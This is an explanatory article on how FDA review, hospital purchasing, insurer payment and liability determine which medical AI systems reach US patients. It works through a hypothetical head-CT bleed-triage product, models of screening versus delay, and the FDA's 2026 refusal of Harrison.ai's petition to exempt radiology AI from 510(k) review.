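# How approval, hospital purchasing, payment and liability shape which medical AI is used

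## What must happen before a hospital can use a medical AI system?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from past cases to help with diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Most of the systems that US regulators have authorized work on medical images, for instance by marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram. In the United States, the routine use of a finished system on patients depends on several institutions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, decides whether a company may sell the system. Hospitals decide whether to buy it. Public and private health insurers, known as payers, decide whether to pay for its use. Courts and liability insurers settle who bears the cost if it injures someone.

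Federal law makes only the FDA's check a condition of sale. The others rest largely on choice, or come into play after the fact.

| Gatekeeper | Question | Standing in law |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | May the company sell it for this purpose? | Required before sale, if the software is a medical device and its type is not exempt from review |
| Hospital | Shall we buy it, and does it work here? | Mostly the buyer's choice, apart from duties such as protecting patient data |
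| Payer | Who pays for each use? | Not a condition of use. Medicare applies standards set in statute; private insurers have more freedom |
| Courts and liability insurers | Who pays if it harms someone? | Courts act after an injury. An insurer's conditions are mostly its own commercial choice |

To see how the checks fit together, suppose a small company has trained software to recognize bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. In a busy emergency department, scans wait in a list until a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading images, gets to them. The software examines each new scan within a minute or two. If it detects a possible bleed, it sends an alert and moves the scan up the list. Otherwise it does nothing. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the benefit, if any, is that bleeds are found sooner.

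The harm is less obvious. A false alarm pushes other patients down the list. If the software misses a bleed, the scan stays roughly where it would have been anyway. That matters little unless staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no bleed, which they may well start to do after working with the software for a year.

### May the company sell it?

The FDA has authority over the software only if it is a medical device. US law defines a device, roughly, as a product that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly by chemical action in the body. Software with no hardware of its own can qualify.

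Some medical software needs no authorization because Congress removed it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the law excludes software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves. The head-scan software does not qualify for this last exclusion because it analyzes medical images.

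The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I is low risk (a tongue depressor), Class II is moderate (a CT scanner) and Class III is high (a pacemaker). Manufacturers in all three classes must register with the agency, follow its rules on manufacturing quality and report adverse events. The classes differ mainly in how much review a device needs before sale. The head-scan software would fall in Class II, under a type that federal regulations call "radiological computer aided triage and notification software".

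There are three routes to authorization. The usual one for Class II devices is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The company picks a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy, the FDA requires the new device to have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ, but the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The invented company would find another firm's triage software for head CT and run its own software on stored scans with known answers. It would have to show that its software performs about as well as the predicate, but not that patients recover better.

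A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification instead. The FDA then creates a new device type, and the first device of that type becomes a predicate for later ones. The FDA does this regularly. In June 2026 it issued an order classifying a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images (FDA, 2026). Its log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), lists another order in September for software that sends notifications about heart conditions.

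Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and applies to Class III devices. The company must provide clinical evidence, normally from trials, that the device is safe and effective.

The FDA usually decides on a 510(k) within 90 days and aims to decide on a De Novo request within 150, not counting the time a company takes to answer the agency's questions. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 calendar days from submission to clearance, according to IntuitionLabs.

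Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software, from 510(k) clearance under certain conditions. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. One reason, Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that clearance of one device does not show that the manufacturer will develop the next one competently. The FDA's log lists another Federal Register notice about exempting these device types on September 16, but the agency continued to clear CT triage software. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reported one clearance that month, and *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reported another in November.

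Clearance covers the product as it stood when the FDA reviewed it. If the company later makes a significant change, such as retraining the model on new scans, it generally has to file again unless the change falls within a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A PCCP describes future modifications and the method for testing them, and the FDA authorizes it in advance. PCCPs are still uncommon. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had one.

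Once the product is in use, the company must send the FDA an adverse event report when it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and for certain malfunctions. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report deaths and serious injuries. A report does not establish that the device caused the harm.

If the device turns out to break FDA rules, the company may have to recall it. The FDA uses "recall" for either removing a product or correcting it, and a correction can be minor. In September 2026, the agency's log included Abiomed's removal of heart pump controllers. It also included a correction to patient-monitoring software, for which GE HealthCare updated the instructions for use. A recall of the head-scan software would probably be a patch.

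### What the FDA has authorized so far

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, updated on September 4, 2026, has 1,614 entries and covers decisions up to June 29. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,553 entries (96%) that came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76%), cardiovascular devices for 154 and neurology for 76. The FDA authorized 42 of the devices in all the years up to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone.

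Many real companies, like the small invented one, have only one product. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes an analysis of the 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025. It found 740 companies, 502 of which had a single authorized device. The exact share depends on how one groups company names. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted only 576 manufacturers for the same number of authorizations.

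Lee and Youn also show that the list is easy to misread. Each entry is an authorization, so a device appears again when an updated version needs a new authorization, and the list has fewer than 1,614 distinct products. "Radiology" refers to the FDA panel responsible for the device, which may not match the department that uses it. The head-scan software would count as radiology even though emergency doctors and neurologists would act on many of its alerts. An authorization is also not evidence that any hospital has adopted the device.

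The list is also incomplete. On its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA calls it "not a comprehensive resource" and says it finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, or by the device's classification. The FDA can therefore miss a device whose summary never mentions AI, and a device whose summary is not yet public has to wait for a later update. According to IntuitionLabs, the list had 691 entries on October 19, 2023, but the September 2026 version contains 807 decisions dated on or before that day. So in late 2023 the list lacked at least 116 devices the FDA had already authorized, about one in seven. The current total is presumably too low as well, though nobody outside the agency can say by how much.

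According to Mesko, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Hospitals that use generative AI tools do so without FDA authorization.

### Shall the hospital buy it, and does it work there?

Clearance allows a company to sell a device, but no hospital has to buy it. Clearance also gives a buyer little evidence about whether the device will help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of authorized AI devices. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search will miss some studies, for example where a product has changed its name. But even if it missed nine out of ten, the great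 majority of devices would still have no such evidence. The FDA's public summaries add little, because the agency says they omit most of what a company may submit. A hospital that wants to know more has to ask the seller or evaluate the device itself.

In a typical purchase, a department head makes the case for the software, and then several offices review it. Information technology staff check whether it will connect to the image archive and the electronic health record, security staff look for ways an attacker could get in, and the finance office asks what it would save or earn. The law also imposes some conditions. For example, if the company will handle identifiable patient records for the hospital, federal privacy rules require a contract that governs how it does so.

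FDA-cleared software may not work well on a particular hospital's patients, and clearance does not require the hospital to check. Testing the system on the hospital's own patients is called local validation. One way to do this is to run the software for some weeks with its alerts switched off and compare its output with the radiologists' reports.

A hypothetical example shows why this can be worth the trouble. Suppose the software catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of scans without one. In a trauma center where 50 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed, it will raise 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about one alert in three is right. In a community hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same software will raise 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so fewer than one in six is right. Radiologists at the second hospital may soon learn to ignore it. A different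 scanner or an older population could also reduce the share of bleeds it catches.

### Who pays for each use?

A hospital may use cleared software that no insurer pays for separately, and this is usually the case with AI. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay. If the hospital runs the head-scan software on an inpatient's scan, the cost comes out of that amount unless Medicare has agreed to an additional payment. According to trade reporting quoted by IntuitionLabs, around ten AI devices had an assigned Medicare payment in mid-2024, when the FDA's list had about 950 entries. That figure is more than two years old.

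Unlike a refusal of clearance, an insurer's refusal to pay does not prohibit a hospital from using an AI system. The hospital must instead fund the system from its general budget or from savings such as shorter stays, and a hospital with thin margins may be unable to do so. By law, Medicare can cover only care that is "reasonable and necessary", while private insurers have more freedom to set their own terms.

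### Who pays if it harms someone?

Suppose the software misses a bleed, the scan waits three hours and the patient dies. The family might sue the radiologist and the hospital for malpractice, the company for selling a defective product, or all of them. How the software was authorized affects their chances. Under the preemption rule, federal approval of a device through PMA blocks many state-law injury claims, whereas 510(k) clearance generally does not.

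Lawsuits come after an injury, but the prospect of one can affect a hospital's purchase years earlier. The hospital's lawyers may insist that the company selling the AI system cover losses its software causes. A liability insurer may ask which AI systems its client uses, charge more for some of them, or exclude them from the policy. Some states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, which makes an insurer's terms harder to refuse than ordinary commercial terms.

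### Which systems get through, or only when?

All this takes time, and the time is easier to see than the benefit. Suppose two companies each make a version of the head-scan software. One version finds bleeds reliably on any hospital's scanner. The other has learned quirks of the scanner that produced its training images, and it misses a third of bleeds on other scanners. Both companies file a 510(k), wait for the FDA, and then spend a year in review by purchasing committees and lawyers.

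If both products eventually reach patients unchanged, the checks have withheld the good one for well over a year and only postponed the harm from the bad one. The delay is useful if someone notices the missed bleeds and either rejects the second product or sends it back for repair. Perhaps only one of the four gatekeepers needs to do this, in which case the time spent with the other three could be wasted. Each gatekeeper's check should therefore be assessed on whether it changes which systems get through, or only when they do.

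## How can screening be told apart from plain delay?

Whether a check changes the mix of systems in use depends on two pass rates. Call the share of safe systems that get through it *a* and the share of unsafe systems *b*. If a share *q* of all systems is unsafe before the check, the unsafe share among those that pass is

qb / (qb + (1 − q)a)

When *b* is smaller than *a*, the unsafe share falls below *q*, and the check is screening. When the two rates are equal, they cancel out, and the share stays at *q* no matter how many systems the check stops or how long it takes.

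Suppose companies have 100 systems ready to sell, and 20 of them are unsafe. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The table compares a check that screens with two that do not.

| Check | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Screening (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Lottery (a = b = 0.8) | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Waiting period (a = b = 1) | 80 | 20 | 20%, but later |

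The formula also works partway through a review, if *a* and *b* count only the systems that have passed by a given date. If a regulator clears safe systems in three months but spends two years questioning the makers of unsafe ones, a larger share of approved systems will be safe in the meantime, even if every system eventually passes.

Sorting systems into safe and unsafe is crude, because the head-scan software might work well at a trauma center and badly at a community hospital. The share of scans that unsafe systems handle matters more to patients than the share of products that are unsafe, and the two could differ greatly if a few companies have most of the market.

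### When is a check worth its cost?

A check can lower the unsafe share and still do more harm than good. Suppose a safe system yields one unit of benefit a month for 60 months and then becomes obsolete, and the screening check takes up six of those months. The 72 safe systems that pass lose six units each, or 432 in total. The eight safe systems that fail lose all 60 units each, or 480 in total. The total loss is 912 units, slightly more than half of it from wrongful refusals rather than waiting.

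In return, the check keeps out 14 unsafe systems. If each would have done two units of harm a month until someone withdrew it, the 14 would have done 28 units a month and taken about 33 months to reach 912. If hospitals had dropped them all after a year, the check would have prevented 336 units of harm, and patients would have been better off without it. If hospitals had taken four years, it would have prevented 1,344 units, more than enough to justify the delay. The six unsafe systems that pass do not affect the comparison, because the check delays their harm by six months without reducing it.

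In general, the check pays if unsafe systems would otherwise stay in use for longer than

T = (1 − q) × [ad + (1 − a)L] × v / [q(1 − b)h]

where *d* is the length of the check, *L* the useful life of a system, *v* the monthly benefit of a safe system and *h* the monthly harm of an unsafe one. The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If only 5 of the 100 systems were unsafe, the same check would need almost 13 years to pay for itself, far longer than the products last. If an unsafe system did 20 units of harm a month instead of two, a little over three months would be enough.

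A check before launch is therefore worth less the faster someone catches bad systems in use. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) reach a related result in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In their model, either the firm looks for harm before launch, at the expense of developing the product, or the regulator investigates afterwards. When investigation after launch is relatively cheap, leaving the job to the regulator is efficient. But in this model, the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch also remove the firm's reason to look for harm earlier, because what it finds can only cost it money.

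How easily a hospital can stop using the software also matters. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose harm becomes visible only after they begin, when they are hard to undo. An emergency department that has reorganized its night shifts around the software's alerts is in roughly that position.

Regulators can combine checks before sale with monitoring afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a planner who tests a product until confident enough to release it, keeps learning while people use it, and withdraws it if enough bad news comes in. Learning in use has no direct cost in this model, but the public bears the harm if the product is bad. A limited release reduces that harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles,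 2026) argues that when an AI system's risks are uncertain, the regulator should be able to require a trial on a small group of users before deciding whether to release it widely or withdraw it.

A check before sale is most useful for faults that give no visible sign. Radiologists will know within minutes if the head-scan software crashes. But if it misses a bleed, nothing happens on the screen, and the patient's wait looks like any other on a busy night.

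### Screening without refusals

A regulator that approves every application may still be screening, because some makers never apply. Carpenter and Ting model this in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm knows more than the regulator about how good its product is, but neither is certain. The firm can pay for tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. In equilibrium, the worst products never reach the regulator, because their makers do not expect to recover the cost of testing and applying. The regulator often cannot distinguish products just below its standard from good ones, so it approves some of them.

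Suppose instead that, in the invented example, the makers of the 14 unsafe systems don't apply because they expect to fail, and eight small companies with safe systems don't apply because they cannot afford the tests. The regulator receives 78 applications and approves them all. The market has the same 72 safe and 6 unsafe systems as before, but anyone who looked only at the approval rate would conclude that the review did nothing. Calculating the pass rates *a* and *b* requires a list of all the systems that companies would have sold without the check, and nobody has that list.

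Review can also screen out an unsafe system without refusing it, by leading the company to fix it. For example, a reviewer might ask how the software performs on scanners from other manufacturers, and the company might find that it performs badly and retrain the model before the FDA decides. The official record would show one application and one clearance, but the formula counts this as an unsafe system failing review and a safe one replacing it.

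The results of a review can also help buyers. If the company has to publish how often its software misses small bleeds, a hospital may pick a rival product, or use this one only where a radiologist reads every scan promptly. Either choice means fewer patients depend on the software, even though the regulator allowed it onto the market.

### How a check can backfire

All this assumes that a system that does not pass the check stays out of use. But its maker may get around the check, for instance by rewriting the product's claims so that the product falls under an exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act. If half of the 22 blocked systems in the example, 7 unsafe and 4 safe, reach hospitals immediately this way, the loss caused by the check falls to 672 units because four more safe systems are in use. But the check then keeps out only seven unsafe systems, and the time it needs to make up for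 the loss rises from 33 months to 48.

Users can also avoid a check by switching to something it doesn't cover. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that slow approval of COVID-19 tests and vaccines pushed people towards substitutes that the FDA does not regulate, such as closing schools and skipping medical appointments, and that these were "hardly safe or effective". A closed school is a doubtful example of a substitute for a vaccine, and districts had other reasons for closing. Mulligan's opioid example is stronger. In 2010 the FDA pursued a policy of replacing the painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush, and several studies concluded that many users switched to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl.

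Addiction makes people unusually determined to find a substitute, but a hospital that cannot buy triage software will mostly carry on without it. With medical AI, the more likely ways around the barriers are that a maker changes what it claims its product does, or that a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a general-purpose chatbot.

### Peltzman's case against the FDA

The best-known argument that a medical regulator keeps out good and bad alike comes from a 1973 study of drugs by the economist Sam Peltzman. A 1962 law required companies to prove to the FDA that a new drug worked before they could sell it. By Mulligan's account, Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. Two findings suggest that the missing 25 were not mostly useless. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law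 than before it. New drugs as a group also held on to their sales no better than before, though they should have done so if the FDA had been removing drugs that doctors would have tried and abandoned. Peltzman put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

In terms of the formula, Peltzman claims that *a* and *b* were both around 0.4. The evidence is indirect, since sales depend on price and marketing as well as on whether a drug works, and nobody can examine drugs that companies never launched. There is also some evidence against his view, at least for safety. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) cites a study by Olson of 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, in which those with long FDA reviews had fewer reported adverse reactions. This could be because longer reviews catch more problems, or because the FDA hurries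 drugs for very sick patients, who have more adverse reactions anyway.

The usual explanation for why an agency would hold up good products for so little gain is that it fears blame. A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by refusing or delaying a good one. (Carpenter and Ting call wrongful approval a Type I error, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it Type II.) The economist Milton Friedman, quoted by Econlib, pointed out that an FDA employee who turns down a drug that would have saved millions of lives suffers nothing, because nobody will know about those lives, but one who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, can expect to be publicly attacked and fired.

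A former FDA reviewer, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but would not sign the approval, because such a quick decision would look bad if anything went wrong. The reviewer waited until the supervisor went on vacation and got the supervisor's boss to sign it.

One such story proves little, but deaths from delay are harder to see and count than deaths from a mistaken approval. Carpenter and Ting give an example of each mistake. Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial in which patients taking it had twice as many heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the drug. In the example of delay, critics estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting note that this estimate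 had no rigorous method and that they know of no attempt to replicate it.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the bias as the weight given to deaths that a drug causes relative to deaths that it prevents. With a weight of 1.5, a patient would only just accept a drug that has a 15% chance of saving them and a 10% chance of killing them, although it raises their chance of survival by five percentage points. They argue for a weight of 1. In the invented example, a regulator who gave harm from unsafe systems a weight of 3 would think the check worthwhile if it spared patients at least 11 months of exposure, when it actually needs to spare them 33.

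Regulators are also blamed for delay. After years of complaints that Americans got new drugs later than Europeans, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Cancer patients know which drug they are waiting for and can campaign for it, but a patient whose head scan is waiting to be read has probably never heard of triage software. Complaints about delayed AI are therefore more likely to come from the companies that make it.

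### The case for a credible veto

Peltzman's calculation treats a review mainly as a barrier. Supporters of review reply that it also creates demand, because people are more willing to use a product when they have good reason to trust it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff formalize this argument in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), a draft of an article that appeared the following year.

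Carpenter and colleagues start from the same game between a firm and a regulator. Because the regulator can veto the product and has a higher standard than the firm, the firm runs more tests than it would otherwise choose to. The results are public, so users know more about each product's quality. They try new products more readily and switch to better ones sooner. In the model, this happens even if review barely improves the average product. The reply therefore does not depend on showing that regulators keep out many bad products, but it does depend on the tests being informative. Carpenter and colleagues also say that they do not model all the costs of review. Their model thus shows that Peltzman may have left out a benefit, but not that the benefit exceeds the cost.

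American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the FDA has not reviewed. In *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, Garthwaite, Chandra and Berger (2026) found that when the FDA later approved a drug for such a condition, the share of patients with that condition who took it rose by 4.1 percentage points, or 40%. The rise came with the approval, not with the start of the trials, and the pattern is more consistent with doctors gaining confidence in the drug than with their facing less paperwork. There was little sign that doctors learned much on their own before or after the decision, which weakens the case for relying on learning in use instead.

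The finding is about drugs, whose approval normally rests on clinical trials, and a 510(k) clearance usually provides much less information. Grennan and Town, writing for LSE, argue similarly that testing heart stents, which are high-risk devices, takes time but gives doctors the confidence to use them. But if a check produces little information, trusting it is dangerous. A 40% rise in use applies to every system that passed, and if *a* equals *b*, unsafe systems make up the same share of those as they did before the check.

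### Four tests for the evidence

Researchers cannot measure *a* and *b* directly, because they cannot observe the harm a system would have done if it never reaches patients. They can look for indirect signs, and four questions are especially useful.

**Does scrutiny rise with risk?** The same six-month check takes 33 months to make up for the delay it causes if an unsafe system does two units of harm a month, but only about three months if the system does 20. So a gatekeeper that spends as long on software for measuring the heart as on software that decides who goes to surgery first is probably spending too long on the first or too little on the second. This is the weakest of the tests, because a long review of a risky system may still find nothing.

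One test is whether systems with stronger evidence at entry have fewer problems later. If systems that companies tested on patients go wrong as often as those they didn't, requiring such tests does little to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. This comparison is easy to get wrong because regulators tend to ask for more evidence about riskier devices, which can make good evidence look useless or even harmful. Popular products also collect more injury reports because more people use them.

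**Do harms rise when a regulator loosens a check?** This test comes closest to an experiment, provided that researchers count harm per use rather than total harm. In the invented example, abolishing the screening check raises the number of unsafe systems from 6 to 20, and abolishing the lottery raises it from 16 to 20, even though the lottery never screened anything. Only the unsafe share distinguishes the two, because it rises from 7.7% to 20% without the screening check but stays at 20% without the lottery. Other rules may also change at the same time, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) applies this test to devices that the FDA moved into a lower class, and concludes that standards and the threat of lawsuits can sometimes substitute for review before sale.

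**Do unchecked systems do worse?** Comparisons should tend to make unchecked systems look safer than checked ones, because lawmakers usually exempt products they expect to be low-risk and makers of exempt products often have no duty to report injuries. If unchecked systems still look worse, that is strong evidence that the check improves safety. If the records show no harm from them, the reason may only be that nobody recorded it.

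## What does FDA review find before an AI device is sold?

FDA reviewers can tell safe AI devices from unsafe ones only if they see evidence that distinguishes them. For 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list, they worked from a 510(k) file, which contains a description of the product, a comparison with a predicate (a device already legally marketed) and the results of tests that the company ran or paid for.

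The FDA publishes only a summary of such a file. Four weeks before it refused Harrison.ai's exemption petition in April 2026, the FDA cleared a version of the company's triage software, Annalise Enterprise, that looks for acute infarcts (brain tissue that has died because a blockage cut off its blood supply) on head CT scans. It is the same type of device as the invented head-scan software. A consultancy's copy of the papers for this clearance, Innolitics' *K253818 · Harrison-AI Medical Pty, Ltd. · QAS · Mar 3, 2026 · Radiology* (2026), covers most of the steps.

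### From predicate to decision

Harrison.ai chose a rival's product, Rapid NCCT Stroke, as its predicate. It compared the two on ten characteristics, including the kind of scan, the users and how alerts reach them. It reported differences in two, the AI model and its performance, and what the software looks for, since the predicate flags bleeding and blockages of large arteries rather than infarcts. The company argued that these differences raised no new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness and that a performance test could settle them.

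That was a standalone test, meaning that the software worked without a doctor. Harrison.ai ran it on 2,027 stored scans from five US hospital networks. Two specialists decided whether each scan showed an infarct, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. At its most sensitive setting for thin-slice scans, the software caught 89.2% of infarcts and did not flag 84.1% of scans without one. The predicate's figures for blocked arteries were 63.5% and 95.1%. These figures don't show which product is more accurate, because the two companies used different scans and looked for different things.

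The summary also gives a figure for "triage effectiveness", a turnaround time of 81.6 seconds, against 2.5 minutes for the predicate. This is the software's speed. The test did not measure whether doctors opened scans sooner or patients got treatment sooner, which would depend partly on false alarms. If 50 of every 1,000 head scans at a hospital showed an infarct, the most sensitive setting would produce about 45 correct alerts and 151 false ones. A stricter setting would produce about 42 correct alerts and 66 false ones.

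The FDA also sets special controls for this device type, which every product of the type must meet whatever its predicate. The test scans must include enough cases from important subgroups, including groups defined by how the scanner acquired the image, and the company must tell users which scanners are compatible. These rules would give a reviewer the best chance of catching the invented product that misses a third of bleeds on unfamiliar scanners, but only if the company tests on scanners it did not use for training, or a reviewer notices that it hasn't.

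Software that marks or scores a suspicious spot usually needs a reader study as well, because the special controls for those types call for evidence that doctors perform better with the software than without it. In the standard design, several radiologists read the same set of scans both ways. If 15 radiologists read 240 scans each way, the company has to pay for 7,200 readings. A reader study can reveal problems that a standalone test cannot, such as doctors following the software when it is wrong. But the radiologists are reading old scans, and they know that their answers won't affect any patient's care.

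FDA reviewers then list what is wrong with the application. *Additional Information Requests* (2024), an NIH guide for inventors, divides these deficiencies into minor ones, which reviewers may settle by email, and major ones, such as missing tests, unclear methods or unsupported claims. A single major deficiency puts the application on hold. The FDA sends the company a letter that should explain, for each deficiency, what the company submitted, why it is inadequate, what the FDA needs instead and how that affects the decision. If the company does not give a complete answer within 180 days, the FDA treats the application as withdrawn.

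If the answers satisfy the reviewers, the FDA declares the product substantially equivalent. The database entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that the agency received the Annalise application on November 28, 2025 and cleared the product 95 days later, on March 3, 2026. The clearance letter gives February 12 as the date of receipt, so Harrison.ai probably sent new material that day. That would fit a hold, but neither document mentions one.

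The FDA cleared the product only for infarcts of at least 5 milliliters outside the brainstem in patients aged 22 or older. The company must warn users that the absence of an alert does not rule out an infarct. An outsider cannot tell whether the company proposed these limits or the FDA insisted on them.

Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) analyzed the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized from April to June 2026.

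| Route | Typical use | Days from receipt to decision |
|---|---|---|
| Special 510(k) | Certain changes to a company's own cleared device | 29 (median) |
| Traditional 510(k) | A new product or a larger change | 170.5 (median) |
| De Novo | The first device of its type | 328 and 485 (two devices) |
| PMA | High-risk devices | No AI device that quarter |

These are calendar days, so they include the time companies spent answering the FDA's questions. If the FDA used all of its 90 days on the median Traditional application, the company took about another 90 days.

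### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai wanted to launch most of its later products without going through this process. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration had already proposed ending 510(k) review for broad classes of devices, including AI software. The Biden administration dropped the plan, as AuntMinnie reported in *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

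The new petition, filed in October 2025, was narrower. Under its terms (Federal Register, 2025), a manufacturer with one clearance for triage software could launch further triage products without a 510(k). A manufacturer with a clearance for any one of three types of detection or diagnosis software could do the same for all three types. The special controls would still require companies to test their products, but the FDA would not review the results before sale. In exchange, companies would monitor performance after sale and supply only sites that trained their users.

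Congress gave the FDA 180 days to answer a petition of this kind. If the agency misses that deadline, the petition is granted automatically, so without a response the exemption would have taken effect around April 20, 2026.

Harrison.ai's main argument was that American patients get less capable software than patients elsewhere. The petition described manufacturers cutting down their products for the US market to a few narrowly defined tasks, as Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. After the refusal, the company repeated its case in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026). Radiologists in Sydney or London can use AI that looks for hundreds of findings on chest X-rays and other scans, whereas the company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT. The company blamed the FDA's demands for evidence, particularly reader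 studies, which it called costly and often unlike real practice. It also estimated that AI assists in around 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks.

Even if the 1% figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the gap the FDA causes, because American hospitals also need money and staff to run the software. The FDA does clear products that look for many things at once, such as the triage software for ten findings on abdominal CT that it cleared in September 2026. But its maker did not have to show that radiologists read better with it, so its clearance is little evidence for or against Harrison.ai's complaint that reader studies make broad diagnostic products too expensive.

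The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither supported nor opposed the petition, but listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. One was that a company's earlier clearance should be for similar technology and similar scans, so that the company could not use a clearance for chest X-ray software to launch software for chest CT. The college warned that companies might otherwise seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption. It also wanted every exempt product to report to an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry. Exempt products would have no 510(k) summary, which is now the main public source on how these products perform, so the college asked for a public description of each one instead.

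The college also worried about who would do the checking instead. Insurers do not pay radiology practices for testing or monitoring AI, and most practices, especially small ones, would have to rely on the manufacturer's claim that a product works. But the college agreed with the company that the FDA could consider replacing reader studies with standalone tests if only doctors who can read the scans unaided are allowed to use the software.

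The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with another, because software for mammograms and software for lung nodules are used on different patients and images and fail in different ways. It also argued that monitoring after sale is not developed enough to replace review, and that radiology AI may fail without anyone noticing.

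According to Carey, the petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and the FDA refused it on April 1. One of the agency's criteria for exempting a device type is that users can readily detect a harmful change before it hurts anyone. According to the petition, radiologists can do this by looking at the images. The FDA answered that doctors may not learn a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy.

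The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. Detection software finds suspicious spots, while diagnosis software scores a spot the user has already picked out, and the two need different tests. The agency added that companies would have designed their own monitoring plans, which it would have had no way to evaluate. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

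Harrison.ai is still bringing products to the FDA, and in November 2026 it announced a Breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). The designation gives the company closer contact with reviewers and priority review, but does not allow it to sell the software.

### What the holds show

The most informative part of the refusal was a statistic. The FDA looked at every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of them on hold, and Carey reports that in each case the reasons included deficient performance testing methods or deficient results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorization for similar software. (In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai described the testing deficiencies as present "in most cases",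 a weaker version of the same finding.)

This is evidence against the petition's central premise that one clearance shows a manufacturer can be trusted to test its next product properly. If that were true, the experienced companies should have had fewer problems with their tests, and at least some of them should have avoided a hold. Under the exemption, some of these companies could have launched products whose tests FDA reviewers considered inadequate.

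Harrison.ai concluded instead that a standard everyone fails at first needs a closer look, and that could also be right. If companies that have been through review before still can't predict what the FDA will ask for, the FDA may be explaining itself badly or asking for too much. Companies may also file before they are ready, because a deficiency letter lists exactly what the reviewers want and costs them less than guessing. In that case the hold rate would be high even if the standard were reasonable.

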